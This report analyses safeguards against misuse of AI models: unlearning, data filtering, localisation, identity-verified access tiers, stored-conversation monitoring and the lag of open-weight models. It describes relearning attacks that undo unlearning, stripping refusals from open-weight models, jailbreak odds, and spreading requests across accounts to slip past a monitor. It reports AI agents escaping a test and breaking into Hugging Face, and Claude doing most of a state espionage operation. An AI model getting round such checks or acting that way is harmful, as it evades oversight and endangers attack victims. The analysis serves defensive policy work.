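Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods, and none of them prevented relearning. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model answered 26% of WMDP's biology questions correctly after unlearning with one standard method, and 63% after retraining on 60 samples. A hardened version of the method held the retrained model to 36%, which is a real improvement, but retraining on 60 samples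 is a very small attack.

A high recovery figure can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) includes a model that unlearning had damaged so badly that it scored 26% on general questions. The retraining attack raised its general score to 55% and also raised its score on the forbidden topic, so the attack had partly repaired a broken model. But in most of the models tested, the unlearning methods that looked best before the attack allowed the most recovery after it.

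One remedy is to train a new model to imitate the unlearned one, a process called distillation. The new model starts with random weights and learns only from the old model's outputs, so knowledge that remains in the old model but doesn't show in its outputs isn't passed on. Rathi and Radford report that Lee and colleagues could match a model trained only on harmless data this way in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). However, Lee and colleagues tested only models of at most 500 million parameters and attacks of at most 500 training steps. Their method also requires the developer to train a new model, and avoiding that is the main attraction of unlearning.

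### Filtering the training data

If knowledge is hard to remove after training, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of key terms, which a larger model compiled from 24,453 documents on the topic. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training set. This check takes almost no computing. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it rates as dangerous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. The strictest version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every document with at least two of the terms, about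 8% of the total.

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so the researchers scored each answer separately to stop the models from comparing the options. On this test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found that these models did no worse on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

The filtered models also resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens of biological text over 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist. Yet the attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could continue for a few thousand more steps at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be scarcer than computing power, since creating the WMDP datasets and questions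 cost more than $200,000. A shortage of text would hinder a novice more than a weapons programme with its own scientists.

The researchers also trained models on false biology, to make them misinformed rather than only ignorant. This often raised the models' scores on the forbidden topic, perhaps because even false text about biology helped them guess better.

Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a 33% reduction in harmful knowledge, which is a fall in the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%. They count only the part of the score above guessing:

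(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The unfiltered model had little of the targeted knowledge to begin with, and the filter removed a third of it. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss of other abilities at this setting, but they didn't test whether retraining would restore the knowledge.

They also found that a classifier can do well in tests but poorly as a filter. Of the six types they tried, one based on a much larger model was best at sorting artificial documents. But when they added it as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

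Dangerous passages often appear in harmless documents. An article about farming, for example, may contain two sentences about vaccines. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to show dangerous skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering worsened performance on medical text as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 7,000. Filtering whole documents had the effect of cutting it by a factor of about 30.

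The finer filter also made relearning much slower. Compared with a model treated with RMU, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered one, and the document-filtered model only 1.5 times as much. The document filter's 1.5-fold advantage is far smaller than the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues report for document filtering, though they compared it with other methods and measured resistance differently.

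Rathi and Radford found that a model can still learn to refuse questions on a topic that token filtering removed from its training data. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. They think this is because the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. The document-filtered model did much worse and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

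### Confining knowledge to a part that can be deleted

Filtering depends on the developer labelling the text correctly. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made their filter much less effective. Localisation is meant to tolerate such errors. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic researchers and others, improves on gradient routing, a localisation method that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024.

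In ordinary training, each piece of text changes every weight in the network a little:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how the model's error would change if that weight changed. Shilov and colleagues control which weights each text can change:

1. They reserve a small part of every layer for the dangerous topic. In their main experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units.
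2. When the text has a "dangerous" label, they set the gradient to zero for all weights outside the reserved part, so only the reserved part learns from it.
3. When the text has a "safe" label, they switch the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
4. When the label is uncertain, they train the whole network as usual.
5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

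The original version of gradient routing blocked the learning signal at the activations. This disturbed learning elsewhere in the network and let more of the dangerous material reach the general weights.

Unlabelled dangerous text still mostly changes the reserved part of the model, because that part already handles the topic. Shilov and colleagues measured this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled text.

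They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. A model treated with RMU relearned the subject in 50 training steps, while theirs took 350. A strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental articles resisted relearning equally well, but the model lost more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects. Localisation required 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

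*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each of the four modules can be switched on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. This could make it cheaper to serve vetted users a more capable version.

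Their method also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When half the training text had no label, the model without the modules predicted the removed topics as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model matched one 85% of the way through. In small models, much of this score reflects general language skills, so even the 60% figure overstates what the model knew about the removed topics.

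### What a model can do without the knowledge

A model trained on data filtered to remove dangerous information can still use that information if a user supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions on biological threats, each accompanied by a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's activations on dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences held up when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text.

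O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right text can also read it without the model's help. This is a good reply if one abstract contains the answer, but a weaker one if the attacker needs a strong model to compare twenty technical papers and work out which one applies.

Models may be able to work out missing scientific knowledge from what they still know, so gaps in their knowledge may offer less protection as they get better at reasoning. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from scattered phrases. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter.

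Filtering seems to work for detailed knowledge but not for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn virology but can be rude without having read any particular text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also judges filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

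Cyberattacks are a hard case because fixing a flaw in a program requires the skill of finding it. Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on research papers and left ordinary program code in the general training set. Removing the module therefore shows that a model can lose the contents of those papers, but not that it can lose the ability to write an exploit. They acknowledge that no method may be able to separate capabilities that overlap this much. A low score on WMDP's multiple-choice questions also doesn't show that a model is unable to write an exploit.

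Even in biology, legitimate users lose something. O'Brien and colleagues found that the model's knowledge of high-school and college biology survived filtering, but they left virology and medical genetics out of that test because these overlap heavily with WMDP. Those are the subjects where a vaccine researcher would be most likely to notice a loss. Refusal can at least depend on who is asking, whereas filtering removes the knowledge for all users.

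*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises a political objection, arguing that the same methods let a government or company suppress any information it dislikes. Somebody who filters a public dataset can influence other developers' models without their knowledge. The objection applies directly to the shared filters that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for to keep weapons-related content out of training data. Publishing the criteria for such filters would let outsiders check their scope, but a very detailed list could point attackers to the most useful material.

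### Evidence from larger models

The experiments on filtering and localisation cover only a few subjects and fairly small models.

| Experiment | Method | Largest model | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Filtering documents | "Medium", no figure given | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering documents | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to threats |
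| Rathi and Radford | Filtering tokens | 1.8 billion | Medicine |
| Shilov and colleagues | Localisation | 254 million | Biology on Wikipedia |
| Roland and colleagues | Localisation | 5 billion | Cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp |

Encouragingly, Rathi and Radford, like Roland and colleagues, found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. But both studies compare filtered and unfiltered models of the same size, while the danger depends on the filtered model's absolute capability. If the factor of 7,000 stayed constant, a filtered model trained with 7,000 times as much computing as Rathi and Radford's largest unfiltered model would be as capable in medicine as that model. For filtering to keep a capability out of larger models, the factor would have to keep growing about as fast as the computing used to train them.

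Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might even reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. A filter that catches 98% of dangerous text would still miss 20 million of every billion dangerous tokens.

Developers filter some of their models' training data but publish few details. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that developers often don't report how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily compare the results. Developers also differ in what they filter. The *Beam Model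 Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future training.

Claude Mythos 5 provides some indirect evidence. Whatever filtering Anthropic applied, the model still knew enough about weapons to need other safeguards.

### Removal and refusal compared

| | Refusal training | Unlearning | Data filtering | Localisation |
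|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Part of normal training | A short extra round of training | Little computing, but some useful text is lost | 5–6% more computing in one test |
| Restoring the ability for trusted users | Relax the refusals | Keep a copy of the original model | Train on the missing text | Keep the reserved part |
| Closing a gap found later | Further training | Repeat the unlearning | Filter again and retrain from scratch | Retrain, if the topic has no reserved part |
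| Protection once the weights are public | A few dozen examples can undo it | As few as ten examples can undo it | Resisted about 300 million tokens in one test | About as good as strict filtering in one test, if the developer deletes the reserved part first |

Filtering and localisation have their clearest advantage in the last row. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users or correct mistakes, so the gaps in the model's knowledge are one of the few protections left. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge, but here it offers little more protection than refusal training.

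For a hosted model, the choice is less clear. A developer can patch a classifier within weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But if it finds that its data filter missed a whole class of dangerous documents, it may have to train a new model and rely on refusals and classifiers until that model is ready. It also has to decide what to filter before training, when it can't yet test the model's abilities. Restoring knowledge is easier than removing it. Rathi and Radford found that a filtered model regains much of the missing ability early in further training, so a developer could add the material back for trusted users at a reasonable cost.

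Filtering can also make a hosted model's classifiers more effective. Someone who wants help from a model that lacks knowledge of the subject has to paste the dangerous material into the prompt or get the model to reason about it at length. Both give the classifier more text from which to recognise the request, as Rathi and Radford point out for long reasoning.

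## Can checking who the user is make up for weak safeguards?

Before a developer can restore dangerous capabilities for trusted users, it has to find out who they are. Knowing this also helps where a filter can't, as in the earlier example of 1,000 people, ten of them criminals, who send identical requests to find flaws in a piece of software. Suppose an identity check approves 90% of the honest people and 5% of the criminals. Then

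odds that an approved user is a criminal = odds before the check × (criminals' approval rate / honest users' approval rate)

= 10/990 × 0.05/0.90 ≈ 1/1,780

Before the check, there was 1 criminal for every 99 honest people. With it, the developer turns away 99 of the 990 honest people, rather than all of them as it would by refusing everyone. The approval rates are invented, and the few criminals who pass are probably those with the most resources, so the improvement in the odds overstates the reduction in harm.

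### From sign-up to the police

A developer can start checking users at sign-up, when their country, email address and payment details may suggest, for example, that one person is opening many accounts. Someone who only wants help with everyday programming may never face a stricter check.

Users who want more access have to prove who they are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks individuals for a passport or similar photo ID and may also require a live selfie. A passport doesn't show what somebody does for a living, so firms that want to use Claude for penetration testing also need professional evidence. An accreditation or public credit for discovering a software flaw can qualify, but a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

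After approval, the developer logs what the user does, reviews anything suspicious, and can ban the user or contact the police. These steps work better if the identity check was reliable. A ban achieves little if the person can return under another name, and the police can act faster on a report that names someone.

However, a user's identity is only part of the evidence about whether they will misuse a model. When OpenAI began verifying organisations in 2025, the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the checks did not cover individual users. She thought preventing misuse also required profiles of how users behave.

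### Trusted access in cybersecurity

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes the tiers OpenAI later added for people willing to prove that they defend computer systems. The program is now called Daybreak and has a lower tier called Blue and a higher tier called Red.

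An individual who wants Daybreak access needs a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key (a small device holding a login credential that nobody can copy). According to OpenAI, approved Blue users still face the standard safeguards on Astra, and only Red users get fewer refusals. Organisations need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, and can connect to it only from approved internet addresses.

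Anthropic started with large organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that companies including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase would use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the first 50 or so. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

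By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's own count. The company says checking and fixing the flaws now takes longer than finding them.

A week later, Anthropic gave the partners Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. In October, it moved them into the top tier of an expanded verification programme.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Time to review |
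|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days (target) |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks (target), currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | No target; the US government takes part |

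Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

Careful vetting is hard at a large scale. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. That is at least a thousand times as many as Glasswing had in June. If a thorough review takes ten hours, reviewing 300,000 applications would take about 1,700 people a year. So the lowest tier's two-day target probably depends on a much lighter check.

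Anthropic can also share a model's benefits without letting more people prompt it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a product that uses the model to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs. Other approved companies may build defensive products on Anthropic's models if their customers can't direct the models or see their raw output. A hospital can learn about flaws in its own software without gaining a tool for writing attacks. A dishonest customer could still scan open-source software that other people rely on, but would have to work out how to exploit the flaws themselves.

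### Trusted access in biology

Biology schemes rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to describe research that fits their institution's mission. The institution must conduct background checks where appropriate, have someone responsible for managing insider threats, and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

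The institution has to cover any liabilities to third parties that OpenAI incurs because someone misused the institution's access. This resembles the card networks' rule that makes a seller's bank pay for fraud, and it gives the institution a financial reason to supervise its staff. But no university could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so this obligation is a much weaker protection in the worst case.

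Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a Life Sciences Verification Program developed with the US government. Fable 5.1 passes life-science research questions to another model, but approved scientists can ask Mythos 5.1 instead. At launch, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By November 2026, life scientists could apply for advanced capabilities, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

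Checking who users are can restore some of the beneficial uses that broad filters block. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. However, the programme accepts only select institutions with service agreements, so a biologist at a small college may still face that friction.

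### Why monitoring needs stored conversations

An approved user can turn to crime or have their password stolen, so the developer still has to watch for misuse after the identity check. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it began requiring that prompts and answers for its most capable models be stored for 30 days. This mainly affected business customers with "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic had discarded their conversations, because it already stored consumers' conversations.

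Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse, such as an espionage campaign, becomes visible only across many requests. A monitor that has to delete each conversation immediately can't detect that a harmless-looking request is the fiftieth step in an attack.

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm after ten suspicious requests within 30 days. An attacker who needs 100 answers and makes at most nine such requests in any 30 days will take about eleven months. The stored record slows the attack even though it never triggers the alarm. The attacker could finish in a month by spreading the requests over a dozen accounts, unless the monitor can link them. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for longer than 30 days, which would make a slow attack riskier.

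By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored data, but a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that the automated systems flag. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

Many companies in regulated industries still could not accept the arrangement. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls. Anthropic's software looks for misuse and sends warnings to the customer's staff. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports, nobody at Anthropic reads these warnings, so the customer has to employ people to read them.

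Checking who the user is should work well when a customer is the victim, for instance because a criminal has stolen an employee's login. It works less well if the customer is the attacker, or if the warnings go to a dishonest employee. When an attack runs through several companies, connecting its parts may also be harder if each company keeps its own records.

While Anthropic was preparing the new system, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors with no data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the real-time classifiers still apply to these customers. But Anthropic had justified the 30-day retention rule by arguing that checking one exchange at a time is not enough, so by its own reasoning the exemption leaves a gap.

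### Three cases

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company detected in mid-September 2025 by a group it calls GTG-1002. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises the company's findings. The group, which Anthropic says was sponsored by the Chinese state, pretended to be a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of an operation against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

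Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies, as The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports. Its monitoring uncovered the campaign only after the group had started attacking. The ban ended the group's use of those accounts, but its members could still try again with other accounts or another company's model.

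The group lied mainly about who it was, which is what an identity check is meant to test. Under Anthropic's current rules, a small penetration-testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work for a client. A false claim that once took no preparation would now take months. That would stop many criminals, but an intelligence service could set up a real company and hire real testers.

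The second case involved far more accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. They allegedly collected more than 16 million exchanges to train their own models. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the allegations, so the figures rest on Anthropic's claims.

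The average account produced about 670 exchanges, a number a busy programmer could also reach. Reading them one at a time would reveal little, because many were requests for ordinary things such as computer code. The exchanges broke Anthropic's rules because of who was asking, from where and for what purpose.

At an assumed $20 each, the 24,000 accounts would have cost $480,000, or three cents per exchange. If identity checks raised the price to $1,000 per account, the same operation would cost $24 million, or $1.50 per exchange. A company trying to catch up with a leading developer might still pay that, but it would be far too much for most criminals.

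The third case is the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account before the shooting but had not reported it to the police. A ban only removes access to the chatbot, so if the person is dangerous without it, someone outside the company has to act to prevent the harm.

If developers reported every user they ban for violent content, most of the reports would probably be about people who will never attack anyone. Suppose a company bans 10,000 such users a year, and five of them later attack someone. Reporting all of them would give the police 2,000 names for each attacker, most of them people who wrote a violent story or said something in anger. Reporting only the 100 most alarming cases might include three of the five attackers, or about one in every 33 names. The police could investigate 100 people far more thoroughly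 than 10,000, but two attackers would go unreported.

These numbers are invented, and a report does not guarantee that the police can prevent an attack. But they show why the threshold for a ban should be lower than the threshold for a referral: a mistaken referral may bring armed officers to an innocent person's door, which is much worse than losing access to a chatbot. A developer that wants to refer more cases safely therefore needs trained people to assess them, as well as a better classifier.

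### False names, resellers and insiders

Criminals can steal identities or pay people to lend them. OpenAI's hardware keys make it much harder to take over an approved user's account remotely, because the thief needs the physical device. They do not help if the criminal enrolled with a false identity, or if the approved user hands over the key for money. Lending an identity or a key is risky because the misuse will lead back to the lender's real name, but that risk is less of a deterrent to somebody who is desperate for money or beyond the reach of the police.

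Resellers pose a similar problem, because the developer may know who the reseller is but nothing about its customers. The distillation campaigns against Claude used commercial proxy services, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. Anthropic's verification programme limits approved organisations to internal use unless they obtain separate permission, and it does not yet allow products that let customers instruct the model themselves. These limits protect the advanced capabilities, but ordinary accounts can still be resold.

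An insider can pass an identity check without lying. A virologist who decides to misuse her knowledge, for example, already has the affiliation, the training and a plausible reason for her questions. She may gain less from the model than a novice would, but she can do more with what she learns. Limiting the number of users helps, because a company can supervise 25 people more closely than 2,500. Anthropic's two higher tiers also require background checks. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, everyone in it loses access until it removes the extra users.

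### Who gets left out, and who decides

Identity checks take some privacy away from honest users. A company that holds both a passport scan and a record of someone's questions can connect a name to a medical worry, an unpublished invention or a politically sensitive investigation. If thieves obtain those records, the user can't change her face or take back her questions. The best reply is that only a small minority of users need advanced capabilities, so developers can let everyone else use the ordinary model without showing a passport. This reply is weaker if developers gradually extend the checks to more uses.

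The schemes also favour people who work for established institutions. Individuals can apply only for the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, which covers finding bugs for rewards but not penetration testing or writing exploits. An independent researcher with an excellent record may therefore have less access than a new employee at an approved firm. Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon, though one early case does not show how most applicants fare.

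Foreign researchers face further barriers. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. In June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that when the government lifted the controls, Fable 5 returned worldwide but Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations.

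Nationality is weak evidence of someone's intentions. Excluding foreigners may make sense for capabilities that a rival government wants, but it also excludes people who defend hospitals and power grids abroad. A flaw they fail to find can harm users in the United States too, since the same software runs in many countries.

Another objection is that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes. A security firm without access may lose clients to an approved competitor. Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it sells its own security product while deciding which other firms may use its models.

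Users have little protection against a wrong decision. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. After a technical error in its own process, OpenAI removed the affected Blue users' access and told them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

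Developers can reply that somebody has to decide who gets the strongest capabilities, since opening them to everybody or nobody would do more harm. Anthropic publishes the evidence it accepts and lets unsuccessful applicants reapply after seven days. That is a reasonable start, but reapplying to Anthropic is not an independent appeal. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also set the criteria for access and hear complaints, which would make it harder for a developer to favour its own customers.

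### Where identity checks work best

An attacker who fails the identity check can still try to jailbreak the public model. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5 this matters a great deal, because both have the same underlying capabilities. Trusted access also gives attackers a second way in. If 1% of them get approved and 2% of the rest succeed with a jailbreak, the share who get help is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 3%

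Trusted access, which gives verified professionals a separate route, can still be an improvement. Suppose that without it, the developer would have to loosen the public filter so that professionals could work, and 5% of attackers would get past it. With trusted access, the developer can make the filter stricter for everyone else. But if the public filter lets half of attackers through, verifying professionals' identities makes almost no difference. The developer could avoid depending on the filter by giving the public a model that lacks the dangerous capability, if methods for removing that capability prove reliable enough.

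Identity checks are most useful when few people have a legitimate need for a capability and most of them belong to institutions that can vouch for them. Advanced work on pathogens is a good example. A novice who wants to make a biological weapon will struggle to show a laboratory affiliation and a credible research project, while most professional virologists can easily show both. Testing the security of power grids is similar. The checks offer less protection against governments and trusted insiders, who can often provide genuine credentials.

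For ordinary cybersecurity work, a light identity check can stop casual criminals and make bans harder to evade, but requiring an institutional affiliation would unfairly exclude many independent programmers and small firms. Identity checks are poorly suited to preventing fraud, because a scammer may need only a polite email or a translation, which millions of honest people also request. Asking all of those people for a passport would create an enormous store of identity documents, and the scammer could still rent a verified user's account.

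## Do safeguards matter when open-weight models exist?

An attacker who can't pass a hosted model's identity check or get past its filter can instead download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and run it on her own machines, where no company can read her requests, patch the model or close her account. If that model is about as capable as the hosted one, the hosted model's safeguards have prevented nothing, but they still burden honest users with refusals, identity checks and stored conversations.

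One incident supports this objection, because limits on access hindered the victim of an attack. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that, according to Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j, Hugging Face defended itself with open-weight models because it couldn't get a capable enough frontier model.

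### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. For each day, it took the open-weight model that scored highest on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It then counted back to the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

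This test is lenient because Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from resampled results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model's actual score had to be higher, the average lag would be six months. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones.

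For cyberattacks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025. AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a model five months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best at cyber tasks, so V4-Pro probably lagged the frontier by more than seven months on this test.

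AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may slightly underestimate their abilities. But its simulated networks had no active defenders, which makes them easier to attack than many real ones.

The table also includes results from *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a newer estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

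| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

None of these estimates measures help with biological weapons, where the lag could be longer or shorter.

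An open-weight model can also be much closer to the frontier on one task than on average. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, on a public benchmark of flaws in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only four months earlier (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a reason to stress how dangerous open-weight models are.

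Averages can also hide occasional successes. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which may be enough for an attacker willing to keep trying.

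### Running a model unseen

Open-weight models have their own safeguards, with mixed results. When CAISI gave 30 openly malicious cyber requests to GLM-5.2, the model refused most of them, even when the testers used public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models CAISI tested. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks.

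These tests cover the models as published. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while keeping most of its ability. Anyone who does this can share the altered copy, so other attackers don't need the skill to do it themselves. Even an unaltered model may be enough for some criminals. Within days of GLM-5.2's release, members of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

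The attacker still needs suitable hardware. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, these take up 320 gigabytes of memory, and an Nvidia H200 data-centre chip has 141. An attacker would need at least three chips, and probably four to leave room for the model's working memory. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, running four chips continuously for a month would cost about $8,600. A novice with the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues assume could afford that, but would also have to set up the servers and judge whether the model's answers were right.

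Someone who pays per request spends much less. AISI estimates that one full attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models. However, these are the developers' advertised prices for their own services, where they could still monitor the user. An attacker who can't afford to rent servers can wait for a smaller model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

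An attacker who runs an open-weight model mainly gains privacy. Anthropic could ban the espionage group GTG-1002 because it could see what the group was asking Claude to do. If the group had run its own model, its targets would have had to discover the attacks themselves. Developers also lose evidence of how many people attempt misuse, which is already one of the least certain numbers in any risk estimate.

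Criminals use open-weight models. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

### What a few months are worth

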